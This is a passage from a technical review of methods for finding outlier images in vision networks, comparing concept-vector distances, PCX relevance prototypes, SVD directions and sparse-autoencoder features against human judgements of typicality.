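| MobileNetV3 | 0.26 / 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.38 |
| EfficientNet | 0.27 / 0.37 / 0.47 | 0.28 / 0.44 / 0.60 |
| ViT | 0.25 / 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.41 / 0.63 |
| SWIN | – / 0.46 / 0.61 | – / 0.55 / 0.72 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.35 / 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.43 / 0.56 / 0.41 |
| DETR | 0.40 / 0.48 / 0.22 | 0.52 / 0.68 / 0.30 |

Low purity shows that many vectors have close neighbours from other categories, which none of the scores described so far takes into account. It is not evidence of sub-concepts, because three separate clusters containing only cars would have a purity of 1. Mikriukov and colleagues report that more than 20 per cent of immediate neighbours came from another class. The problem is smaller for people than for other categories. In DETR's second encoder layer, the retrieval score for the five nearest neighbours was 0.92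 for people, 0.71 for animals and 0.68 for vehicles.

Paulke and colleagues' networks separated concepts much better. In the best of them, every cluster contained a single concept. But roads and trees are easier to tell apart than cars, buses and trucks.

An analyst can also check whether an image's nearest neighbour in another concept is closer than its nearest neighbour in its own. Mikriukov and colleagues use the share of such images to measure how far one concept intrudes on another, and they found that cars intruded most on trucks. Applied to single images, the test partly meets Rosch's objection that a typical member should also have little in common with neighbouring categories. However, the result depends on how many images each concept has. Mikriukov and colleagues suspect that cars stood out because the collection contained so many of them, and drawing the same number of images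 from each concept would reduce this effect. The test will also flag an object labelled as both car and truck.

### What turned up in the top-ten lists

Mikriukov and colleagues ranked people, motorcycles, airplanes, cats and capybaras by cumulative distance in one layer of each of their six networks, and looked at the ten highest-ranked images in each list. They describe three kinds of outlier:

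- images with broken masks, such as the capybara that had only its contour marked;
- images that lack key parts of the concept, often extreme close-ups, such as the hand;
- images with complex or novel contexts, such as a capybara's head in front of people or other animals. They also put blurred and distorted photographs of cats here.

They think similar animals side by side, such as a cat and a dog on a sofa, may be especially hard, because the vector needs unusual features to separate the two.

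They inspected the images by eye and did not count how many fell into each group, so we can't tell whether broken masks made up half of the lists or only a handful of cases. They also did not compare the lists with randomly chosen images. This matters most for the complex contexts, because MS COCO is full of cluttered scenes and ten random photographs of cats would include some too. Broken masks are more convincing because they are presumably rare.

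Cumulative distance also can't show whether the hand was an isolated outlier or one of a small group of close-ups. Ranking the same vectors by distance to their nearest neighbours would help settle this and would take seconds to compute.

### Checks before trusting a ranking

**Vector length.** A concept vector's outline depends only on where the weighted sum is positive, so the weights (4, −3) and (8, −6) give the same outline even though the two vectors are 5 units apart. Once the silhouette is right, larger weights still lower the loss by pushing its values closer to 0 and 1, so a vector can keep growing until the fitting program stops. An object that stands out clearly from its background may therefore get an unusually long vector and a high outlier score, even though it was easy to outline.

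Dividing each vector by its length removes this effect. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examined a similar problem in the whole-image features of transformer classifiers. In SwinV2 and DeiT3, extreme values were far more common than in a Gaussian cluster, and normalising the lengths made the features much closer to Gaussian. Normalising did not have this effect in ViT-augreg, where the lengths were already roughly as expected. Since LoCEs are a different kind of vector, it is safest to rank them with and without normalisation and see which images change rank. The noise tests by Mikriukov and colleagues can't show which ranking is better, because their similarity measure ignores length while their outlier score does not.

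**Mask size.** A car that fills 1 per cent of a 16 × 16 activation map covers only two or three positions, so its vector will probably be noisier than that of a car filling half the picture. A plot of outlier score against mask area shows whether the ranking is mostly a list of small objects. If it is, the analyst can rank each image only against others with masks of similar size. However, this ranking will miss objects that are unusual only because they are small in the image, such as a tiny elephant.

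**Failed fits** belong on a separate list before scoring starts, because they also affect the scores of other images. A failed vector can be close to zero, and normalising it would scale it to unit length in a more or less arbitrary direction. Failed vectors may also lie close together, so a nearest-neighbour score would make them look ordinary. Weak fits need watching too, so it helps to print each image's overlap next to its score. In EfficientNet's last layer, for example, the overlap on MS COCO averaged 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.28.

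Mikriukov and colleagues fitted their GMMs after reducing the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together. They say UMAP preserves local density, but acknowledge that reducing dimensions distorts the information. The distortion is serious for outliers because UMAP rescales distances around each point and ties every point firmly to its nearest neighbour, however far away it is. A lone vector can therefore land at the edge of a dense cluster. The maps are good for browsing, but outlier scores should be calculated from the original vectors.

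The ranking's stability can be tested by starting the fit from small random weights, adding faint noise to the photographs or changing the comparison resolution, and then counting how many images stay near the top. Changing only the random seed is no test when the fit starts from zero, because such a fit gives practically the same vector every time. Two random lists of 50 out of 500 images share five on average, so an overlap of eight would be a bad sign and an overlap of 40 a good one. GMMs and UMAP depend on the seed, so they need several runs. If several copies of the network differ only in their training seed, comparing their lists shows whether an outlier appears in only one copy.

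Averaging an image's ranks across layers is better than averaging its distances, because distances have no common scale. The untrained network that Paulke and colleagues used as a baseline separated concepts worst, yet its average distance within a concept was about 2, compared with 3.4 to 8.9 in the trained networks.

*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) argues that concept vectors must be stable before anyone uses them to find errors in safety-relevant systems. Its stability measure includes both how consistent a concept's vectors are and how well they separate from those of other concepts. Consistency alone is not enough, because vectors that barely respond to the image would also be consistent.

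### Where to cut the list

Separating the outliers from the rest of a ranking requires a threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses a common rule, which sets the threshold so that a chosen share α of the nearest-neighbour distances in a reference collection lies above it. With 500 images and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 475th-smallest distance, and 25 images exceed it. For new images, α is roughly the false-alarm rate. But when the analyst applies the rule to the reference collection itself, it always flags 25 images, even if nothing is wrong with any of them.

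If the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-square distribution, which gives a theoretical cut-off for outliers. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets its threshold this way. For vectors of 256 weights, about 1 per cent should have a squared distance above 312. The share could be far higher in the networks where *Mahalanobis++* found frequent extreme values, and a concept whose vectors form several clumps violates the Gaussian assumption.

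A more honest cut-off is the number of images someone has time to check. If each image takes a minute and there are six hours to spend on 19 concepts, that allows about 19 images per concept. Some of these should be randomly chosen images, mixed in so that the person checking doesn't know which are which. If the top 20 contain six bad masks and a random 20 contain one, the ranking is saving work. The analyst can then continue down the list in batches and stop once several batches in a row contain no more problems than the random images.

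## How to find outliers when no concept labels exist

Fitting a local concept embedding requires a mask, so someone must decide beforehand which concepts to outline. The most characteristic feature behind one classifier's "carton" predictions was a watermark, which few people would think to outline in photographs of cardboard boxes.

Some methods need no concept labels because they start from the network's own features. Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) compares the features behind one prediction with those behind other predictions of the same class. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most across images. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. PCX needs class labels such as "carton", but any classifier's training set already contains them.

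### Scoring a prediction by the features behind it

A channel that responds to water may be highly active in a photograph of a flamingo and still have little effect on the answer "flamingo". PCX therefore describes an image by its relevance scores, which estimate how much each channel contributed to the prediction. Dreyer calculates them with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the network's score for one class and distributes it backwards, layer by layer:

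Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ))] Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the later layer, zᵢⱼ is what neuron i in the earlier layer contributed to neuron j's input, and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If neuron j has a relevance of 5 and received 6 units of input from a "red" neuron and 4 from a "water" neuron, LRP assigns 3 to the first and 2 to the second. The program then adds up each channel's scores over all grid positions and scales the totals so that their absolute values sum to 1.

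The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute a relevance vector for every training image of a class, at one layer.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) to these vectors. The centre μᵢ of each cluster is a prototype, and the training image closest to it serves as its illustration.
3. For a new image, compute the relevance vector ν for the predicted class and its log-likelihood under that class's GMM. A low value marks the prediction as an outlier.
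4. Subtract the nearest prototype, Δ = ν − μᵢ. Positive entries show features that the prediction used more than usual, and negative entries show features that it used less.
5. To find out what a channel responds to, look at the training images in which it was most relevant.

Suppose a layer has only three channels, for feathers, red colour and water, and the flamingo prototype is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A photograph of a pale flamingo in a wide lake has the relevance vector (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). It differs from the prototype by (0, −0.3, 0.3), so the prediction relied more on water and less on red colour than usual. If each score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at this vector is e⁻⁹, or about 1/8,000, of the density at the prototype. With a full covariance matrix, the likelihood also accounts for how the scores vary together. A pale flamingo in a lot of water might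 be rare even if pale flamingos and flamingos in a lot of water are each common.

The difference vector is the main advantage over the distance scores used for concept vectors, which rank images without showing why they are outliers. However, the network classified several of Dreyer's low-likelihood examples correctly. One was an ostrich behind a fence, with fence features over-used and features for the shape of the head missing. Another was a bald eagle hanging in a room as an exhibit, with features for the yellow beak and the usual surroundings missing.

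### What the tests of PCX measured

Dreyer tested PCX on three older image classifiers: VGG-16 (2014), ResNet-18 (2015) and EfficientNet-B0 (2019). For the outlier test, Dreyer modelled the relevance vectors of eight ImageNet classes drawn at random from one animal family, such as terriers or snakes, and used images from five other classes in the same family as outliers. Dreyer ran this test seven times for each of seven families.

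The table gives the average AUROC as a percentage. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random outlier above a random ordinary image, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. "Input × gradient" multiplies each activation by its effect on the class score, and guided backpropagation is a variant that ignores negative effects.

| What describes the image | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
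|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance from LRP (ε-rule) | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| Input × gradient | 70.4 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 66.2 | 74.8 | 73.5 |
| Mean activation | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Maximum activation | 54.3 | 57.7 | 57.3 |

Relevance scores did much better than activations, some of which were barely better than chance. These results are averages over many layers. Deeper layers generally did better, so using only a late layer should give higher figures than these.

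However, the test's outliers are members of other categories, such as a lynx among tabby cats, whereas a concept-level outlier would be an unusual tabby. The figures are still good evidence for using relevance scores rather than activations, but they don't measure what share of the lowest-ranked tabbies are unusual.

The covariance matrices contributed less than the relevance scores. When Dreyer replaced the GMM with k-means and measured the Euclidean distance to the nearest cluster centre, the AUROC fell only to 69.0 for VGG-16 and 76.7 for ResNet-18. EfficientNet's fell more, to 77.6. K-means is therefore a reasonable choice for small classes, since it needs no covariance matrix.

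Dreyer also tested whether PCX, with one Gaussian per class, can detect images from unfamiliar sources. The table compares PCX with three standard methods by average AUROC over the three networks and four outside collections. Softmax confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its answer. Energy combines the network's raw scores for all classes into one number.

| Method | Bird photographs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
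|---|---|---|---|
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| PCX, Euclidean distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| Softmax confidence | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |

PCX was best on the birds, while Energy was slightly better on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. Energy's average on the birds was low mostly because it scored about 71 with EfficientNet, compared with 95 and 96 with the other two networks. PCX scored between 97 and 99 with all three.

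In the last row, PCX uses a single Gaussian per class, which makes its likelihood closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. The main differences are that the Mahalanobis method uses activations instead of relevance scores and shares one covariance matrix between all classes. The comparison suggests that much of the gain again came from the relevance scores.

The bird collection has about 30 training images per class, far fewer than the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, so the program has to modify the covariance matrix before inverting it, usually by adding a small constant to the diagonal. This constant alone determines how much a deviation counts in every direction in which the 30 images do not vary. For classes this small, trying several constants shows whether the same images stay at the top of the list.

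Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) extended PCX from classifiers to other kinds of network in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*. They applied it to a YOLOv6 model that detects cars in drone images of floods. In one validation image, the model had mistaken a roof window for a white car. PCX labelled the detection as an outlier, and the difference vector showed that the model had over-used a feature for the side windows of white vehicles.

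That explanation would help an operator, but it is a single example. Heydari and colleagues do not report how many of the detector's false car detections PCX flagged, or how many real cars it wrongly flagged. The detector made many errors that could have served as examples, since its F1 score for cars, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.57.

### Frequent errors are not outliers

Many of the "carton" photographs in ImageNet have a grey Chinese watermark across the whole picture. When Dreyer examined VGG-16's prototype for this class, the most characteristic feature was one for the watermark. The watermark is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of the concept. Watermarked cartons look typical under PCX because so many of the others have the same mark, while a photograph without it deviates from the prototype. The image with the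 lower likelihood may therefore be the one that the network classified using more relevant features.

The same class also contains photographs of cats sitting in cartons. With a single Gaussian, they appeared as a cluster of outliers, and the relevance scores showed that VGG-16 was using cat features as evidence for "carton". The model gave these images a high probability of being cartons, so a search for uncertain predictions would have missed them. With eight Gaussians, the cats got their own prototype, so a new photograph of a cat in a carton lies close to a prototype and PCX rates it as ordinary.

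A small cluster can have a higher peak density than the main one if it is narrower. Suppose cats in cartons make up 5 per cent of the carton class and form a cluster of the same shape and size as the main one. The density at the centre of the cat cluster is then 0.05/0.95, or about a nineteenth, of the density at the main centre. If the cat cluster is instead half as wide in ten of the layer's directions, its peak is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times higher. That makes it about 54 times as dense as the main centre, so ranking by density would place the cats in cartons as the most normal cartons in the collection.

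This is a weakness of outlier detection in general, since any score based on density or near neighbours rates whatever is frequent as normal. It can also cause a score to miss images from unfamiliar sources. VGG-16 classified a blurry picture from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, as a "Windsor tie", and PCX rated the picture as familiar. A blur feature was highly relevant both for this picture and for one of the tie class's prototypes, because many training photographs of ties have a low resolution. The failure was at least easy to understand once Dreyer compared the picture's vector with the prototype's.

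An analyst therefore has to inspect the prototypes as well as the outliers. For each prototype, it helps to look at:

- about six of the closest training images
- the two or three most relevant features
- the share of the class that the prototype covers

A reviewer then judges whether each of these features belongs to the concept. For 1,000 classes with eight prototypes each, the reviewer has to look at 8,000 prototypes, which is a lot of work but far less than looking at more than a million images. Dreyer found other doubtful prototypes this way, including white wolves behind fences and tennis balls with dogs, as well as groups of wrongly labelled images.

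With too few prototypes, a small group can stay hidden inside a large one. Dreyer's single prototype for "fireboat" showed boats spraying water, and boats that weren't spraying appeared separately only with more prototypes. However, the more prototypes there are, the more they change when refitted on a different part of the data. Fitting one, two, four and eight prototypes per class is a sensible compromise. A group that is an outlier when one prototype is fitted but gets its own when eight are fitted, like the cats in cartons, is worth examining closely.

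Once someone has recognised a prototype as faulty, it can be used to check new predictions. In the flood detector, one of four prototypes consisted of blurry cars and covered 11 per cent of the training samples. Heydari and colleagues suggest warning the user whenever a new detection is closest to this prototype, even if the detection's likelihood is normal. The other three prototypes were white cars, dark cars and red ambulances. This grouping by colour is unsurprising because they took the features from the detector's first stage, and a later layer might well have grouped the cars differently.

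### Finding the directions in which images differ

PCX requires a backward pass through the network for every image and a separate model for every class. SVD is simpler and can use the activations alone. Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, average each channel over the grid, so that every image becomes one vector φ with as many numbers as the layer has channels. They put the vectors of all images side by side in a matrix Φ and decompose it:

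Φ = U S Vᵀ

The columns of U are orthogonal directions in latent space. The diagonal matrix S lists how much of the data each direction accounts for, from most to least, and V describes the individual images. The product uᵀφ gives an image's position along a direction u.

A direction can account for a lot of variation without affecting the network's answer. Graziani and colleagues therefore multiply each image's position along a direction by the gradient along that direction, which measures how much a small step would change the class score. They average the product over the images of a class and compare it with the values for all other classes. The directions where the class exceeds the others most become its concept vectors. The top direction corresponded to the striped coat for "zebra" and to glossy reflections for "bubble".

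The published procedure doesn't subtract the average activation before the decomposition. In a layer whose activations are never negative, the first direction therefore mostly points towards that average and reveals little about how images differ. Subtracting the average first is easy and probably better for finding outliers.

To flag images, they use the interquartile range (25th to 75th percentile) of the positions along the concept vectors. By definition, half of all positions lie outside this range. They isolate 10 per cent of the images that lie outside it but do not specify how they choose them. A common and more specific rule flags any value more than 1.5 times the width of the range beyond either end. If the quartiles are 2 and 6, the width is 4, and the rule flags positions below −4 or above 12. In a Gaussian distribution, it would flag about 0.7 per cent of values.

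In a test on Inception V3, a 2015 classifier, the method flagged 23 per cent of a sample of one in every hundred ImageNet training images. The share can be this large because the flags from several directions add up. For instance, five independent directions that each flag 5 per cent of the images would together flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent.

| Images | Accuracy on flagged images | Accuracy on the rest |
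|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 validation images | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The network did worse on the flagged images in both cases, but the differences are small. Flagging training images by a random direction or a single random neuron gave an accuracy of 0.92, so the concept vectors improved on this by only two percentage points. The method flagged 220 of the 1,000 validation images, and a five-point gap in accuracy between those and the other 780 could easily be due to chance. At these accuracies, the flagged images contain about 59 of the roughly 230 errors, or 26 per cent, compared with the 22 per cent expected from flagging at random.

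Graziani and colleagues also report inconsistent figures. They count 184 misclassified images among those flagged and give this as 1.8 per cent of the training sample. The sample would then contain about 10,200 images, 2,350 of them flagged, and an accuracy of 0.90 on the flagged images would mean about 235 errors, not 184. This is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers, though it does not change the overall picture.

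The examples are more persuasive than the accuracies. The flagged images included a drawing of a weasel that the network classified as a comic book, a low-resolution safety pin that it classified as a can opener, and a shovel next to a lawn mower, where both labels would be correct. Another image showed two ants on a wooden surface but looked like a cliff. Someone cleaning a dataset would want to see images like these, although the researchers do not report how many of the flagged images were like this.

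Applying the rule to a whole collection can also flag ordinary images of a rare class. Zebras are rare in ImageNet, so every good photograph of a zebra has an extreme position on a direction that corresponds to stripes, and the rule would flag it. Calculating the quartiles separately for each class avoids this. Where there are no class labels, the network's predicted classes can replace them, but they work less well for misclassified images, which will be compared with the wrong group.

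A direction can also respond to several unrelated things. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) describes a direction for "police van" that responded to tyres and police lettering, but also to the chests of dogs. To separate these responses, the researchers clustered the images that lay furthest along the direction and used the centre of each cluster as a new vector. The images formed a single cluster for most SVD directions, but at least two for most individual neurons.

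Graziani and colleagues also showed people five image regions, four from one concept and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The 30 participants were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that people can usually make sense of the directions, so an analyst may be able to name what is unusual about a flagged image. But the clustering step discards outliers and any cluster with fewer than about five images. This makes the remaining concepts cleaner but can remove rare ones, so it is better to keep a list of the discarded images.

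### Describing images with a dictionary of features

SVD can't find more directions than the layer has channels, while a network may represent many more things than that. A sparse autoencoder gets around this limit with a dictionary that is much larger than the number of channels. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, trained one on CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. CLIP turns each patch of an image into a vector z. The autoencoder computes feature activations f(z) from it and then approximately reconstructs z from them:

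f(z) = ReLU(Aᵀz),  ẑ = Bᵀf(z)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and A and B are matrices of learned weights. There are typically 16 or 32 times as many features as numbers in z. Training minimises the following loss:

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ f(z)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation, so only a few features stay active for any one patch. (Choi and Lim print the penalty as applying to z, but they can't have used that, because z is the input and training doesn't change it.) Averaging a feature's activation over all patches gives its strength in the image.

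To understand a feature, ConceptScope collects the images that activate it most and has a language model describe them. The description is only for human readers. ConceptScope then determines the feature's role in each class by masking parts of the images and comparing how well CLIP matches the class name to the full image, to the image without the region where the feature is active, and to that region alone.

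ConceptScope scores how necessary and sufficient each feature is for matching an image to a class. Suppose the match between a photograph and "sea turtle" is 0.30, falls to 0.20 without the shell, and is 0.27 with the shell alone. The shell's necessity is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, its sufficiency is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, and its score is their average, 1.2. If the match is 0.29 without the sand and 0.12 with the sand alone, the sand's score is about 0.72. ConceptScope averages these ratios over the images of a class, then calls features with unusually high scores target concepts and all others context concepts. A context concept that is unusually strong in the class is a bias concept. About 75 per cent of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15 per cent are underwater, so "beach" is a bias concept for them.

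ConceptScope looks for features that are frequent in a class but not needed to recognise it, so it can find a frequent error, such as the cats in cartons, that an outlier score would treat as normal. Choi and Lim tested this on collections with known biases by retrieving the ten images that most strongly activated a suspected bias feature and counting how many contained the bias. On NICO++, the hardest collection, 73 to 74 per cent did, compared with 60 to 67 per cent for the best earlier method. On two easier collections, ConceptScope and two earlier methods all reached 100 per cent.

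One way to find unusual images is to divide the test images of each class into four groups, according to whether their target concepts (such as a turtle's shell) and bias concepts (such as a beach background) are stronger or weaker than in the class's average training image. Images with both strong are the most typical, and images with both weak are the least. The 34 ImageNet classifiers tested on these groups were most accurate when both were strong, followed by only the target strong, only the bias strong, and neither strong. Weak target features thus went with more errors than an unusual background did. The order was the same for ordinary photographs and for sketches.

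A feature's strength is an average over all patches, so a turtle that fills a small part of the picture has weak target features even if it looks ordinary. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore reflect small objects rather than unusual ones. Splitting the images at the average also produces broad groups rather than a list of rare images. For a ranking, it would be better to sort the images of a class by the strength of their target features and compare only objects of similar size.

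The features come from CLIP, not from the classifiers under test. They are fine for checking a dataset, but finding what is unusual for a particular network requires training the autoencoder on that network's own activations.

In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) looked for outliers without concept labels, using three transformers that classify medical images. For each class, they found the 20 features with the highest average activation and added up their directions. For each new image, they added a small amount of this combined direction to the network's last layer and measured how much the predicted class's score rose. The score changes little if the image already has the usual features of its class, so a large rise suggests that these features were missing.

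The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for recognising images from categories the network had not seen in training, such as a different eye disease.

| Method | Endoscopy | Retinal scans | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the class's features | 79.6 | 93.7 | 95.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.1 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Softmax confidence | 51.0 | 51.8 | 92.2 |

The new method was the best of 13 on the retinal scans and tissue samples, but the Mahalanobis distance beat it on the endoscopy images. The endoscopy collection had only 2,400 training images, while each of the others had more than 60,000. Chhetri and colleagues had first trained the autoencoder on a much larger set of endoscopy images, but they suspect that the features were still not specific enough to the classes.

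They also looked for images that the network had confidently assigned to a wrong class although the features of that class were almost inactive. A clinician who didn't know which images these were picked them out from groups of correctly classified ones and noted that they lacked the usual signs, such as the pyloric opening (the passage from the stomach to the intestine). A search for outliers should find images like these, because the network's confidence doesn't reveal the error. Only one clinician judged the images, and the researchers had selected them for high confidence and low activation, so the exercise shows that such images exist but not how common they are.

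### How far the features match human concepts

An outlier found with an SAE is only as meaningful as the SAE's features. Choi and Lim report that the best single feature for an attribute, such as a texture or an emotion, predicts its presence with an average F1 score of 0.72 across six collections. Asking a language model whether an automatically generated caption mentions the attribute scored 0.58 at best. But they used labelled images to select the feature and its threshold, while the caption method didn't use any. Without concept labels, an analyst has to recognise the right feature from its top images and guess the threshold.

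Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list several ways in which features can fail to match human concepts, and each of them can produce false outliers or hide real ones:

- **Splitting** spreads one concept over several features. A striped belly may activate one feature for stripes and another for the belly, so neither is a reliable sign of the attribute.
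- **Absorption** leaves gaps in a general feature where more specific ones take its place. If a "Siamese cat" feature replaces the "cat" feature for Siamese cats, an ordinary Siamese will look like a cat image without any cat in it.
- **Composition** merges things that often occur together. If a single feature covers both turtles and beaches, masking can't separate the animal from its background.

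Absorption is probably the worst of these for outlier detection because it affects typical images. A simple precaution is to check which other features are active in a flagged image before concluding that the concept is missing.

A feature can also match a concept by coincidence. For example, a feature that responds to beaches will correlate with turtles in ImageNet. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues created pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. If a group of features really represents "striped belly", it should become active when the stripes appear and inactive when they disappear.

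Klotz and colleagues applied this test to autoencoders trained on CLIP and on DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. Larger dictionaries matched the human annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to the edits. This is plausible because a dictionary with more features is more likely to contain one that happens to correlate with an attribute. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Of the measures they evaluated, only their own two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones with random weights. A good score on one of the other measures is therefore weak evidence that the features mean anything.

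An analyst can run a small version of the test without the original data. They can take 20 images from the class, use an image editor to change one thing in each, such as removing the beach, and check whether the supposed "beach" feature switches off while the "shell" feature stays on. They can also train a second autoencoder with a different dictionary size. If an image is an outlier with one autoencoder but not the other, the dictionary may be the cause.

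### Which method to use

The published tests used different networks, images and definitions of an outlier, so their scores don't show which method is best. The choice depends mostly on what the analyst has to work with and what they want to know.

| Method | What it requires | What it flags | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX | class labels, a backward pass for each image, preferably hundreds of images per class | predictions that rest on unusual features | frequent errors become prototypes |
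| SVD | activations, and gradients to select the relevant directions | images at the extremes of a direction | typical images of rare classes look extreme |
| SAE | many images for training, and time to interpret the features | images that lack the usual features of their class | features that don't match human concepts |

PCX is the best starting point for a trained classifier or detector, because it uses the features that affected the prediction and shows which of them were unusual. SVD is easy to set up and suits a first look at a large collection, especially an unlabelled one. SVD's measured advantage over random directions is small, so it is especially important to compare the images it flags with randomly chosen ones.

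An SAE takes the most work, and is worth training when an analyst will study the same network or type of image repeatedly, or when the main worry is a bias that affects a large part of a class. Based on the endoscopy result, a simple distance score seems better when there are only a few thousand images. For general photographs, an analyst can skip the training by using an existing SAE for CLIP, as long as the question is about the dataset and not about a specific network.

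These methods can also identify concepts to fit vectors to. If a prototype reveals that watermarks matter in "carton", someone can outline the watermarks in a few dozen photographs, or try a segmentation model that accepts short phrases, and then fit a vector to each watermark. These vectors can be used to study how the network represents watermarks and to find images in which it does so unusually.

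## How to compare the network's outliers with human judgement

An outlier ranking shows which images a network represents unusually, but not whether people would find those images odd. To find out, an analyst can ask people to rate the images, then sort them into a two-by-two table, with rows for whether the network represents an image unusually and columns for whether people find it odd. The images below come from earlier sections and have no human ratings, so their columns are guesses.

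| | Ordinary to people | Odd to people |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to other images of the concept in the network** | a nearby car in full view, labelled "car" | a cat sitting in a box, labelled "carton" |
| **Far from other images of the concept in the network** | a carton without the watermark that many other cartons have | a hand, labelled "person" |

An image that people find odd, such as a cat in a box, can get a low outlier score because the training set contains many similar pictures. The score can also be low because the layer doesn't respond to what people find odd about the image. A wicker car has an unusual material but the usual shape, so a layer that responds mostly to shape would place it among the other cars. Counting similar images in the collection helps distinguish the two explanations. If there is only one wicker car and its score is still low, the material probably has little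 effect on that layer.

The carton without a watermark is the opposite case. It looks like a plain cardboard box to people, but it lacks part of the network's usual evidence for "carton". A bad mask, a grainy photograph or a very small object can have the same effect. These images deserve the most attention, because someone browsing the collection would have no reason to stop at them.

Even when an image is an outlier for the network and also looks odd to people, the reasons may differ. For example, a person may find an image of a hand odd because the face and torso are missing, while its concept vector may be unusual mostly because of the table behind the hand.

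The number of images in each cell depends on the cutoffs the analyst chooses. Suppose there are 500 images, and the analyst selects the 50 that people find oddest and the 50 with the highest outlier scores. If the two lists share 20 images, rather than the five expected by chance, they agree fairly well, but each still contains 30 images that are not on the other.

### Three ways to ask people

**Typicality ratings** are the most direct measure. Raters see a photograph and a category name and rate how good an example of the category the photograph is, often on a seven-point scale. If the ratings of an image have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their average has a standard error of 0.5 with nine raters and 0.25 with 36. A new group of raters could therefore easily reverse the order of two images whose averages differ by 0.3.

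Raters also need to compare the image with others from the collection. A network's distances depend on the birds in the collection, but someone who sees only the word "bird" will think of the birds they know. *Perspective* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a rating tool that shows other images from the collection next to the one being rated. Some are random members of the class, some cover its whole range, and some look similar to the image but may belong to other classes. The first two kinds should stop raters from calling common images odd, and the third should show them when an image would fit better in another class.

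Four groups of 50 crowd workers tested the tool. Three groups each saw one kind of comparison image, and the fourth saw all three kinds. The fourth group identified atypical images most accurately on average, but the differences were not statistically significant, perhaps because each worker judged only six images. The paper's discussion nevertheless calls the improvement significant.

Showing raters the collection also has a drawback. If half of the birds in it are penguins, raters will notice and may stop calling penguins odd. Their ratings will then agree better with the network's distances, but only because they have adjusted to the same collection. It makes sense to show the collection to only half of the raters and compare the two groups' average ratings. An image that seems odd only to the raters who didn't see the collection is unusual in general but common in this dataset.

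For concept vectors, it also helps to ask raters about the object and its setting separately, because a LoCE depends on both. An ordinary cat in a strange place should get a good rating for the cat and a poor one for the place.

**Labeller disagreement** requires a different question. People see the photograph without a label and choose a category from a list. Entropy expresses the spread of their answers as one number:

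H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of people who chose category k. If 45 out of 50 people say "cat" and 5 say "dog", H is 0.47 bits. An even split between the two gives 1 bit, and full agreement gives 0. CIFAR-10H, a public companion dataset, already provides about 50 answers per image for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

The list of categories affects the result. With only "person", "dog" and "car" to choose from, everyone will call the hand a person. If the list also includes "hand", most people will probably choose that.

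**Viewing time** measures how long people need to see an image to recognise what it shows. The experimenter shows a photograph for a fraction of a second, replaces it with a noise pattern and asks what the photograph showed. The noise pattern interrupts the visual processing that would otherwise continue. Different groups see the photograph for different times, such as 17, 50, 150 and 500 milliseconds, because people recognise a photograph more easily the second time they see it. The image's minimum viewing time is the shortest time at which most viewers answer correctly.

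This measure needs many viewers. If the true success rate at 50 milliseconds is one half, 20 viewers will usually give between 6 and 14 correct answers. Ordinary screens also limit its precision, because a screen that refreshes 60 times a second can't show an image for less than about 17 milliseconds.

The three measures can rank the same photographs quite differently:

- A clear picture of a penguin gets a poor typicality rating as a bird, but everybody agrees that it is a bird and recognises it quickly.
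- A pickup may split people between "car" and "truck" even though it is a perfectly ordinary pickup that they recognise at a glance.
- A distant car at dusk may take a long time to find, but anyone who finds it will call it a normal car.

Each human measure therefore corresponds to a different measure of the network. Typicality ratings are the natural comparison for an image's distance from other images of its concept. Labeller disagreement fits better with whether the image's nearest neighbour belongs to another concept. Viewing time is closer to how hard the image is to recognise at all, so it makes more sense to compare it with the network's errors or confidence.

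### One correlation can hide two different problems

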